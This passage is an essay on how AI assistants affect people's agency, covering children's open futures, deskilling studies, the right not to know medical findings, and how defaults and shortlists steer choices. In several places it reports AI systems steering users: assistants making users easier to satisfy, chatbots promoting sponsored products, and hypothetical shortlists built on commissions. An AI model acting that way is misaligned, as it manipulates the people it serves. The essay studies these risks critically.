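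Parents also can't raise a child neutrally, as the political theorist William Galston objected. Murdoch replies that Feinberg never denied this, and expected parents to pass on their values. On her reading, a religious upbringing is compatible with an open future if the child can still choose a different life as an adult. Feinberg also considered the puzzle that a child can't determine her own life until she has a character, which other people will have helped to form. He answered that her character forms gradually. Even a small child has inclinations of her own, and she contributes more to each later stage.

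Millum's more basic objection is that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, she may take it, even though he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A baby hasn't made any decisions to respect, so the rights she will have as an adult don't by themselves limit what her parents may do today. Millum also thinks the example of the baby's legs is misleading. Cutting them off would be wrong even if she would never have walked. It would also take away a general capacity, whereas the mother who moves her son takes away only particular opportunities.

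Defenders can reply that a capacity to choose is of little use to someone with nothing to choose from, so children need a reasonable range of options too. Millum finds this sensible, but points out that we would first have to work out which options children are owed, and the right to an open future can't be used to determine that. In *No right to an open future* (2025), he concludes that any justified claims made in the name of this right rest on children's interests or on other, less controversial rights.

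### What an adult owes her later self

An adult can decide for herself, so her assistant has no general authority to hold options in trust for her. If the woman with the job offer wants to take it, the assistant should accept on her behalf, even if it expects her to change her mind.

But she may want different things by the time she lives with the result. In her second year abroad, she might want to be near a parent who has fallen ill. Nobody can ask her now what she will want later, and she may not give her future interests enough weight when she decides. The assistant could raise those interests without overruling her, for example by suggesting that she ask for the right to leave after six months. The same concern applies when people limit their own future choices. A limit that made sense at 25 may be a burden at 45, so the assistant could ask them to renew it from time to time.

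Millum's distinction between capacities and opportunities is also useful here. People use up particular opportunities all the time, and often should. But if a person lost a capacity, such as the ability to judge offers or to notice that someone is steering her, the loss would affect every later decision she makes. An assistant therefore has more reason to protect those capacities than to protect any one opportunity, such as a job.

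### Assistants that change what people want

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an assistant can gradually reduce people's control over their lives while doing what they intend. What people intend depends partly on what the assistant shows them. For an assistant trained to win approval, making its user easier to satisfy may be simpler than solving a hard problem. The user may not notice, because people can feel in control when they aren't.

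The researchers illustrated this with a simulated person who chose 10,000 times among four actions with the same average reward. When the value of each action drifted at random, the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that slightly raised the value of whichever action it rated best. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influence, yet the person ended up choosing one action almost exclusively.

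The result makes sense because random pushes mostly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. Ten thousand random pushes of size 1 typically produce a shift of about 100, and 10,000 nudges of 0.005 in the same direction produce a shift of 50. The simulation shows that small, steady influences can matter, but not that real assistants have them. The simulated person also earned more reward with the AI, so under a simple desire theory, the change might count as an improvement.

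Mitelut and colleagues propose that an assistant should look ahead to what people will be able to pursue after it acts, as well as whether they would approve. They score a person's future agency as

K = Σ Uᵢ × f(gᵢ)

where f(gᵢ) reflects how much goal i would contribute to her well-being and how able she will be to achieve it after the action. U is 1 if the action leaves that score no lower than before. Otherwise it is a number ζ, which the designer sets to penalize the loss.

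As written, the formula doesn't penalize the worst losses. Suppose two goals score 10 each, and an action raises the first to 25 but lowers the second to 4. With ζ at 0.5, K is 25 + 2, or 27, instead of the 29 it would be without the penalty. If the action wipes out the second goal, K is 25 whatever ζ is, because ζ multiplies zero. The assistant would still prefer that action to leaving both goals at 10, where K is 20. Penalizing the size of the drop, as relative reachability does, would avoid the problem.

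The test also requires judging which goals promote well-being. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration covers slavery and arbitrary arrest but would give an assistant little guidance on whether to write a user's code for them.

### Skills lost or never learned

A person who can no longer do a task without her assistant loses an option whenever the assistant is unavailable. Some of the most direct evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. An AI system can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that they compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and after the centers introduced it. The doctors found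 adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent after.

Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told reporters that the result surprised him and that overreliance on AI might be part of the cause, according to Fortune (2025). But the study wasn't randomized, so differences in the patients or the season could also explain some of the drop.

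*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. Among inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had significantly gained or lost skill, but the margin of error allows for a drop of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

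Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 programmers were given two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

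The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
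| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway. The experiment also measured what people failed to learn in about half an hour, not the loss of skills they already had.

Other studies suggest that the type of use matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Practice that showed signs of AI use was associated with slower improvement, except among users linked to elite competition teams. In both studies, people who were already struggling may have relied on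 AI more.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments often find that people perform better with AI, but afterwards perform the same or worse without it. It adds that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

An assistant doesn't need to help a person keep every skill. A lost skill matters more if she will sometimes have to work without AI, if she needs it to catch the AI's mistakes, or if it would take years to relearn. For skills like these, the assistant could offer her occasional practice without its help, which would also show whether her skills were declining.

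### Assistants for children

Children have more to lose from an assistant that does everything for them, because many of their skills and preferences are still forming. Suppose a nine-year-old tells his assistant that he is bad at math. An assistant that tries to please him might do his homework and recommend hobbies that don't involve numbers. By 16, he might be unable to study engineering, though neither he nor his parents ever decided against it. The assistant could instead give hints, keep suggesting things he hasn't tried, and stop relying on what he said about himself years ago.

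Parents will also give the assistant instructions. Millum discusses a case from the philosopher Mianna Lotz in which a child of atheist parents wants to attend a church meeting. Lotz argues that the child's right to an open future means the parents shouldn't stop the child from going. Millum thinks respect for what the child wants now would explain this just as well.

If the child asks her assistant what happens in a church, it could answer honestly, tell her what her parents believe, and let the family decide whether she goes. If her parents had told it to pretend that other religions didn't exist, obeying would damage her ability to think for herself, an ability even Millum would protect. As she gets older, her own wishes should count for more. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child similarly gives weight to children's views according to their age and maturity.

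## Information as an added option and the right not to know

Telling someone a fact can give her options she didn't have, as when a woman with a job offer learns that she can get a later start date by filling in a form. But people often turn down free information about their own health and marriages, even though information seems safer to add than options such as jobs or desserts, since they can ignore whatever turns out not to matter. An assistant that reads someone's messages every day may infer such information without being asked.

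### Why free information never hurts an ideal decision maker

Suppose a man has a growth with a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. An operation would certainly remove it, but would cause him some pain and require time off work. The table shows how well things would turn out for him, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What he does | Harmless (70%) | Dangerous (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the operation | 80 | 80 | 80 |
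| Leaves the growth alone | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Has a perfect test, then decides | 100 | 80 | 94 |

Without a test, he should have the operation. A perfect test is worth 14 points to him, because it would spare him the operation if the growth is harmless. A test that is right 90 percent of the time is worth about 10.

The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967. If u(a) is how well things go when he takes action a, then

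average over signals of [max E(u(a) | signal)] ≥ max E(u(a))

The left side is what he can expect if he sees the signal and then picks the best action. The right side is the best he can expect without it. The left side can't be smaller because he is free to ignore the signal, which is also why quasi-option value can't be negative. It is larger only if some possible signal would change what he does. The Stanford University course slide *Value-of-Information* gives both results as basic rules.

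David Blackwell had proved a related theorem in the 1950s. If one experiment's results are a garbled version of another's, the clearer experiment is at least as useful to every decision maker, whatever their goals. Information therefore seems more likely to be theory-neutral than extra job offers.

The theorem assumes that the information is free and that getting it doesn't affect the events the person is trying to predict. It also assumes that the person has exact probabilities and updates them correctly. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide.

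### What the theorem leaves out

Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited illness that gradually damages movement, thinking and mood. Each child of a carrier has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the gene. Suppose a 45-year-old man whose mother had the disease has finished having children and wouldn't change his plans whatever a genetic test showed. The test would then have no value for guiding his decisions.

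The test could still change how he feels. If good news would raise his well-being by 10 points, bad news would lower it by 30, and the two are equally likely, the test would lower it by 10 points on average. This doesn't contradict Good, whose formula counts only the effects that knowledge has on well-being through a person's actions, and so leaves out dread.

But dread is hard to predict. *Psychological interventions for individuals affected by Huntington's disease* (Ciucă, Trif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's anxiety and depression before the test predicted their later distress better than the result did. Some people who learn that they don't carry the gene feel guilty, or feel they must do something extraordinary with their lives. However, these findings come from people who chose to take the test, and those who declined might have coped worse with bad news.

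Knowledge also changes what other people can ask of him. Until he finds out whether he carries the gene, he can honestly tell an insurer that he doesn't know. Once he knows, his children may expect him to tell them. In some countries, people who know they have HIV can commit a crime by not telling a sexual partner. These pressures are like the ones Velleman described, but they come from learning a fact rather than receiving an offer.

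Before the test, he can find out his result or remain ignorant, but once he learns it, he can't unlearn it. *The Right to Know*, a paper about unexpected findings in medical research, points out that forcing information on people takes that choice away. If a measure recorded only whether he knew his result, telling him would reduce his empowerment from 1 bit to 0. An assistant that recorded only the state of the outside world would detect no loss.

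A good reason not to know may also stop applying. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that in November 2026 the US drug regulator agreed to consider what could become the first approved treatment to slow the disease. If the regulator approves the therapy, a result that would have changed nothing for this man might affect what care he seeks.

### The right not to know

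The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (the Oviedo Convention, 1997) entitles people to any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". UNESCO's 1997 declaration on the human genome supports each person's right to decide whether to learn the results of a genetic test.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the convention gives the example of a patient who has a cyst removed but doesn't want to know what kind it is. His consent to the operation is still valid. The convention lets national law make exceptions to the right not to know. A doctor might tell an unwilling patient about a predisposition if knowing is the only way to prevent the disease, or about a condition the patient could pass on to others. *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know* (Mirshekari and Zargari,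 2025) describes enforcement of the right as inconsistent.

The bioethicist Roberto Andorno defended the right not to know in 2004 on grounds of autonomy. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, recount his example of Peter, who takes part in a study and declines to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease. If the researchers told Peter anyway, they would be making a decision that belongs to him. Andorno limited the right to people who have said they don't want to know, because nobody should presume that they don't. He also held that the right is overridden when respecting it would leave someone else at risk of serious harm.

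Critics think autonomy counts against Peter. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argued in 2001 that a right to ignorance is incompatible with autonomy, since people need the relevant facts to govern their own lives. Rosamond Rhodes argued in 1998 that anyone who wants others to respect her decisions has a duty to inform herself before making them.

Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, replies that someone who declines a genetic test can still be the author of her own life. This is plausible for the man at risk of Huntington's. He knows his chance is 50 percent, so he can save money in case he falls ill and tell a future partner about the risk. It is less plausible for someone who has never heard of the risk she faces, because she can't plan for it.

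Davies and Savulescu think defenders and critics of the right not to know mean different things by autonomy. Defenders usually mean doing what one wants, while critics often mean a duty to govern oneself. Davies and Savulescu argue that the first view can't support an unlimited right and that the second can't justify rejecting the right altogether. Dive (2021) proposes in *From a Right to a Preference* that doctors treat the wish not to know as a preference and weigh it against other considerations.

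Harris (2020), in *Is there a right not to know?*, argues that patients can have a right not to know against doctors only if the doctors or their profession grant it, because otherwise the right would conflict with everyone's freedom to speak honestly. Even if this argument holds for doctors, it is weak for a personal assistant, which has no obvious claim to speak freely against its own user's instructions.

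Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, argues that patients may have a duty to find out medical information if their ignorance would burden other people or a public health system, but that they can still have a right that doctors not tell them.

It can be impossible to respect the wishes of everyone in a family. Suppose the man at risk has an adult daughter. Her risk is 25 percent, because he has a 50 percent chance of carrying the gene and, if he does, she has a 50 percent chance of having inherited it. If she tests positive, he almost certainly carries the gene too. She has a strong interest in knowing before she has children, but he may guess her result from her expression. If they share a family assistant, it could at least keep her result out of anything it tells him or plans for him.

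### How many people decline to know

Worldwide, an estimated 17 to 24 percent of people at risk of Huntington's choose to take the test, according to Ciucă and colleagues. Some of the rest may have put it off or have no clinic nearby, rather than firmly deciding not to know.

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova et al., 2025) combined data from 564,497 people in 25 countries and found that about 30 percent avoided medical information or were likely to. The rate was 24 percent for diabetes, 29 percent for cancer, 40 percent for Huntington's and 41 percent for Alzheimer's. This pattern fits the idea that people avoid news they can't act on, but the Alzheimer's estimate comes from only three studies and has an uncertainty range of 2 to 81 percent.

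The Huntington's figure also suggests that more than half of people would want to know, far more than take the test. This may be because the figure includes people's predictions of what they would do. An assistant that asks its users the same question in advance should expect some of them to change their minds.

People were more likely to avoid medical information if they felt overwhelmed by information, feared stigma or distrusted the medical system. How threatening they found the disease made no difference on average. Offer and colleagues also planned to analyze what happens to people who avoid medical information, but couldn't find enough data. So there is good evidence that avoidance is common, but little evidence about whether it is good for people.

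Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel call choosing not to know something *deliberate ignorance*. In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero apply the term only if the information is free and the person cares about the answer. Drawing on Hertwig and Engel, they list four motives: avoiding bad feelings, keeping a pleasant surprise, gaining a strategic advantage, and being fair, as when a jury doesn't hear about a defendant's earlier crimes.

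Interviewers asked 1,016 German adults at home whether they would want to know certain things today. About 88 percent didn't want to know when they would die, and 90 percent didn't want to know when their partner would. When asked to imagine being newly married, 86.5 percent didn't want to know whether the marriage would end in divorce. Across the German survey and a similar one in Spain, 40 to 70 percent preferred not to know about happier things, such as what they were getting for Christmas.

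Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero attribute these answers to regret. In their model, a person compares the most she could gain from knowing with the most she could lose, and ignores how likely each is. Suppose she would gain 20 points from good news and lose 50 from bad news. She would decline to know even if the chance of good news were 95 percent, although knowing would gain her 16.5 points on average. The model also predicts that people will be less willing to know as the event gets closer.

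The questions were hypothetical, but people have also turned down real information. Hertwig and Ellerbrock estimated in 2022 that, of the people who believed the East German secret police had kept a file on them, more than half had not read it. Some feared finding out which friends or relatives had informed on them.

### When an assistant finds something nobody asked about

Assistants can already infer a lot about people's health. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a system that used a language model to draw conclusions about people from data on their phones. Of these, 8.5 percent concerned medical conditions and 2.6 percent mental health, and participants confirmed that some were accurate. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a user who makes media about blindness didn't recall telling ChatGPT about a disability and thought the assistant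 had "picked up on it".

That user already knew about the disability. Suppose instead that an assistant detects signs of an illness in how people type. Of every 1,000 users, 20 have the illness. The assistant flags 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 who are healthy. If it tells everyone it flags, it will alarm 49 healthy people to reach 18 who are ill. That may well be worthwhile if early treatment works and a simple blood test can reassure the healthy ones. Telling them is much harder to justify if there is no treatment. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) notes that AI systems can state false things fluently and confidently, so an assistant can also sound surer than it should.

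*Asking first* can give away the answer, though it seems more respectful. If the assistant asks "Would you like to know something about your health?" only when it has flagged someone, a user who understands this can work out that her chance of having the illness has risen from 2 percent to 27 percent. If she says no, she is left worried and without an explanation.

Clinics that offer predictive tests for Huntington's avoid this problem by discussing the decision with patients before testing. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* describes people weighing the wish to plan their lives against fear of a bad result and worry about their children. Nobody knows the result yet, so the conversation can't reveal it. An assistant could likewise ask every user at the start which kinds of finding they want to hear about, and ask again once a year. Graeme Laurie, who defends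 the right not to know as a form of privacy, has suggested a register where people could record such wishes.

The assistant must then behave the same way whether or not it has found anything. As with the employer's question about salary, a refusal to answer reveals nothing only if the assistant always refuses. Suddenly suggesting neurologists would also give a finding away. A lie would keep the secret, but the user could no longer trust the assistant when she did want to know.

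An assistant that waits to be asked protects people who would rather not know, but fails those who would want to know and have no reason to ask. A woman who sends her assistant a holiday photo won't ask about a mole on her shoulder that has changed shape. Unless she has opted out of such warnings, the assistant should tell her to have it checked, because a doctor can test it and early treatment could save her life.

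Waiting to be asked makes more sense for a prognosis. A cancer patient who asks how to manage nausea has not asked how long she is likely to live. Someone who agrees to learn one fact has not agreed to learn the next. *Exploring mutation carriers' preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* notes that researchers are developing tests to predict when carriers of the Huntington's gene will fall ill, so people who have chosen to learn that they carry it may face a further choice. But if the cancer patient asks her assistant to put all her savings into a ten-year bond, her prognosis matters to that decision. The assistant could ask whether she wants to consider her health in making it. She already knows she is ill, so the question reveals much less than it would to someone who doesn't.

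The case of a failing relationship is harder. Suppose the woman with the job offer is about to turn it down for her boyfriend's sake, and her assistant infers from their messages that he is likely to leave her. The information could change a two-year decision, so its value for action is high. But the assistant may be wrong, and telling her could cause the breakup it predicted, so one of the theorem's assumptions fails. The boyfriend also wrote his messages to her, not for a machine to analyze his intentions. The assistant could suggest that she talk to him about their plans before she answers the employer. If it suggests this to every user weighing a move against a relationship, the suggestion doesn't reveal what it inferred about him.

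A person who doesn't want to know something about their health may still need protection from others who want to know it. In an example from *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), someone mentions terminal cancer to a chatbot and later applies for life insurance. The insurer's AI system has access to the chatbot's memory and recommends refusing the application, although nobody looked up the conversation. The same could happen with an illness the chatbot inferred but never mentioned, and the applicant then wouldn't know why the insurer refused. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* points out that the rules protecting health information in medical settings don't currently cover mainstream chatbots.

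*From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) proposes agents that would show people what organizations could infer about them and help them use or suppress those inferences. If a user preferred not to know, such an agent could routinely ask companies to delete all health inferences about her, without telling her whether there were any. She would be much like the patient who had his cyst removed without learning what it was.

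## How assistants narrow choice through defaults and shortlists

An assistant also decides which options its user sees, even for something as ordinary as a flight. Suppose the woman with the job offer wants to visit the city for a weekend. Of the 200 combinations of flights that would get her there and back, her assistant shows her three, and she takes the first.

She could have asked for the other 197, so by the original definition she has log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits, of empowerment over her flights. But her *consideration set*, the options she actually thinks about, contains only three flights, which give her at most 1.58 bits. If she takes the first flight 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent, her effective empowerment is 0.92 bits. If she always takes the first, it is zero, because the assistant's ranking determines which flight she gets.

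The assistant influenced her choice in several ways. It left out 197 flights, perhaps because a full list would have overwhelmed her. It put one flight first and described it as $40 cheaper than the next, without dwelling on the 5:50 a.m. departure. It could also have set a default by saying it would book that flight at six o'clock unless she objected, or booked it and then told her she had 24 hours to cancel. In each case, she could still end up on any of the 200 flights.

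Whether a shortlist of three flights narrows a traveler's choice depends on what she would have done without it. She might have opened one airline's website, looked at five results and bought the second. Three well-chosen flights could easily serve her better. Applying non-obstruction means making this comparison, which requires predicting what she would have done on her own. A count of reachable flights would be the same for a good shortlist as for one made up of the three flights that pay the assistant's developer the highest commission.

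### How much defaults change what people do

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets on 73,675 people and found that uptake was 0.68 standard deviations higher when people had to opt out than when they had to opt in. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the difference was about 27 percentage points. In one well-known case, 86 percent of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrollment was the default, and 50 percent when it wasn't.

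The results varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were significant in the expected direction, ten weren't significant, and two were in the opposite direction. Defaults had larger effects on what people bought than on other decisions, which matters for an assistant that shops.

Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. The evidence on nudges in general is much more disputed than the evidence on defaults. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations across 447 effects from 212 publications. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data, correcting for studies that researchers ran but never published. The table shows how the averages changed.

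| Kind of nudge | Before correction | After correction | Plausible range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |

Maier and colleagues call the evidence on structure undecided, so their title is stronger than their result for defaults.

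The blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different nudges means little. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects that the correction assumes true effects are spread evenly around their average. If that average is near zero, almost half of all nudges would have to backfire, yet 91 percent of the published effects are positive. Researchers may have hidden the failures, or most nudges may do very little while a few do a lot, and the data fit both explanations. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues estimate that 21.5 percent of nudges have an effect above 0.3, so they don't claim that every nudge fails.

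Larger collections also suggest that typical effects are small. New Economics Papers' *Nudge and Boosting* (2025) summarizes a study by Tim Kaiser and colleagues that pooled 269 meta-analyses of ways to change behavior, including nudges and incentives. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after. Data Colada describes a comparison in which nudges had an average effect of 8.7 percentage points in academic papers and 1.4 in government trials. The government figure excludes changes to defaults, though, so it doesn't measure their effect.

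Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their own average, but they used an older method and advise caution about the result. None of these studies tested defaults in assistants, so I would be overconfident if I estimated the size of their effect.

### Why people stay with a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three explanations for why defaults affect choices. Switching takes effort. People may read a default as advice from whoever set it. If they think of the default as what they already have, they judge the alternatives by what they would lose. Two coders rated how strongly each study's design triggered each of these. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Chile made opting out of organ donation much harder when it began requiring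 a notarized statement instead of a ticked box.

An assistant can easily trigger all three. "I've picked the 9:40 for you" sounds like advice from something that has read her calendar, so she has more reason to trust it than a pre-ticked box on a form. If the assistant has already booked the flight, she will compare other flights with one she already has, and switching will mean canceling and searching again.

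*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's Operator and Google's Project Mariner as examples of consumer agents that could already order groceries, fill in forms and book flights on a user's behalf. A user whose agent books a refundable flight has a day to change her mind, but she has no such chance once it has emailed an employer.

### What shopping agents pick

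An agent that makes a shortlist also chooses from a list that someone else arranged. Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked AI agents to buy something suitable for a typical person. For each of eight product types, they created 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly changing prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

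All three models in the main experiment chose products in the top row more often. With two of them, a seller could move a product from the bottom row to the top, roughly double its price and sell just as often. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose more often from the middle two. A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to 8 or 9 percent. An "Overall Pick" badge raised it to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model.

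Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page. So the flight at the top of the woman's shortlist may be there partly because it was near the top of a booking site's list.

Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite the description of one product per category, without inventing features. In a quarter of the tests, the product's share of sales rose significantly, in two cases by more than 20 percentage points.

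These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones probably have different biases. One update during the study switched a Gemini model's bias from the bottom row to the top. A user who had learned to allow for the old bias would have had to start again, and probably wouldn't have known that it had changed.

An agent can also push products on purpose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 people chose eBooks, some of which were randomly selected to be sponsored. Many more people picked a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it than when it had a traditional placement in search results. The researchers also gave people the choice of keeping their book or taking a dollar, and found no significant evidence that those in the chatbot group valued their books less. But people can be content with a book even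 if they would have preferred another they never considered.

### Similar answers from different assistants

A user who distrusts one assistant's shortlist can ask another assistant, but this helps only if the second one suggests different options. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared answers from 25 language models to open-ended requests. When each model wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

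*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reanalyzes the metaphors and finds one dominant image followed by many rarer ones. It also questions the similarity threshold of 0.8, because 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request scored above it. Some of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question. The critique doesn't settle whether the models are too alike, and a dominant image is still a problem for someone who reads only the first answer.

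Shopping agents differ more in what they choose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25 percent of the time. But some stapler brands never sold. If most people shopped through agents like these, shops might stop stocking those brands, and then even people who shopped for themselves couldn't buy them.

### Users who hand over the judgment

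Sometimes the user asks the assistant to decide. In 500 of the *HumanAgencyBench* tests, a simulated user asks the assistant to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to act on the answer. The user also gives a reason for not deciding alone, such as stress. The 25 models scored 39 percent on average for leaving the decision to the user. Developer averages ranged from 18 percent for xAI to 60 percent for Anthropic. The typical answer expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

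A recommendation isn't necessarily a fault. A friend who gave an opinion about the post abroad, with reasons, would be more useful than one who refused to. The benchmark's designers say that its scores shouldn't become training targets and that people disagree about what supports agency.

Another 500 tests give the user an odd priority that conflicts with a conventional one, such as saving money. For example, a user who loves palindromes might want to pay extra for a flight numbered 1221, but her assistant might keep steering her back to a cheaper one. A model scores well if it helps the user act on the odd priority. The average score was 42 percent. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but had the lowest average on these tests, at 25 percent.

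*Who's in Charge?* estimated how often real people give up their judgment, which studies of simulated users can't show. It used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One category covered users who handed Claude actions that depend on their values, such as deciding what to write to a partner. Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the study's three kinds of disempowerment, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

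In many of these conversations, people asked what to say and accepted complete scripts, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some later returned to say they regretted messages the assistant had drafted, writing "It wasn't me." The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. The true rate is probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the assistant.

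Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The researchers allow that these users may have liked something that was bad for them in the long run, or may have wanted someone else to decide. Deferring isn't disempowering in itself under their definition, and someone who hates writing emails may be glad to approve a draft that says what she means.

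### Whether a list can be neutral

Any list has to put one flight first. Alphabetical order favors some airlines, and ordering by price favors early departures. If the assistant sets no default, the woman gets no flight unless she answers, so that is a default too. Picking three flights at random wouldn't favor any flight, but it would include her best one only 1.5 percent of the time.

An assistant can still avoid some biases, though it has to decide what makes a flight good. It could choose three good flights and then shuffle them, so that no airline gains from always being listed first. It could also rank the 200 flights several times, with the list in a different order each time, and combine the rankings, which should cancel much of the position bias that Allouah and colleagues found.

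Developers' published guidelines address why an assistant steers users more than how it presents options. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to steer users in pursuit of their own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or through selective emphasis. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. Both would rule out a shortlist secretly based on commissions. But an assistant with no such motive still leaves out 197 of 200 flights when it shows three, and neither document settles which three it should show.

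### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some evidence supports *asking before ranking*. When Allouah and colleagues told shopping agents to put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price and relied less on the "Overall Pick" badge, though some position bias remained. Newer assistants are also more likely to ask. In *HumanAgencyBench*, 12 older models scored under 10 percent for asking about crucial missing information, while the newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81 percent.

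But the assistant's questions can also steer her choice. If it asks about legroom and never about price, she may end up with a sponsored airline that has plenty of legroom. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* tests this kind of influence, though only with simulated shoppers. She could reduce the risk by saying what matters to her before the assistant asks questions.

An assistant that deliberately varied its alternatives would offer a traveler the cheapest flight, the fastest and the one with the latest return, instead of three nearly identical morning flights. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found that prompting reliably makes a model's answers more diverse, so this is easy to do. The experiment didn't address whether people choose better from varied lists.

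The evidence for requiring an active choice comes from outside AI. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes a study of organ donation in which 82 percent of people agreed to donate when that was the default and 42 percent when it wasn't. When people had to choose, 79 percent agreed. The default of not donating had apparently moved many people away from the answer they would give if asked. An assistant could similarly ask a sample of users to choose, then set the default to match their answers.

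Active choice requires attention from the user, so it makes sense for an email to their employer but not for a seat assignment. The choice also has to be real. An "Approve" button under a flight the assistant has already selected is closer to a default.

Telling people about a nudge doesn't seem to weaken it, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation. Their susceptibility does depend on whether they already wanted the option it favors. A notice such as "these results are ranked" will therefore probably not protect the woman much. In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) call for more varied research on the subject.

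Telling her what the assistant left out could do more, because she can act on it. "I left out flights with a stop, and the cheapest of those would save you $90" gives her a fourth flight to consider. It takes a few seconds to read, and she can ignore it if she hates changing planes.

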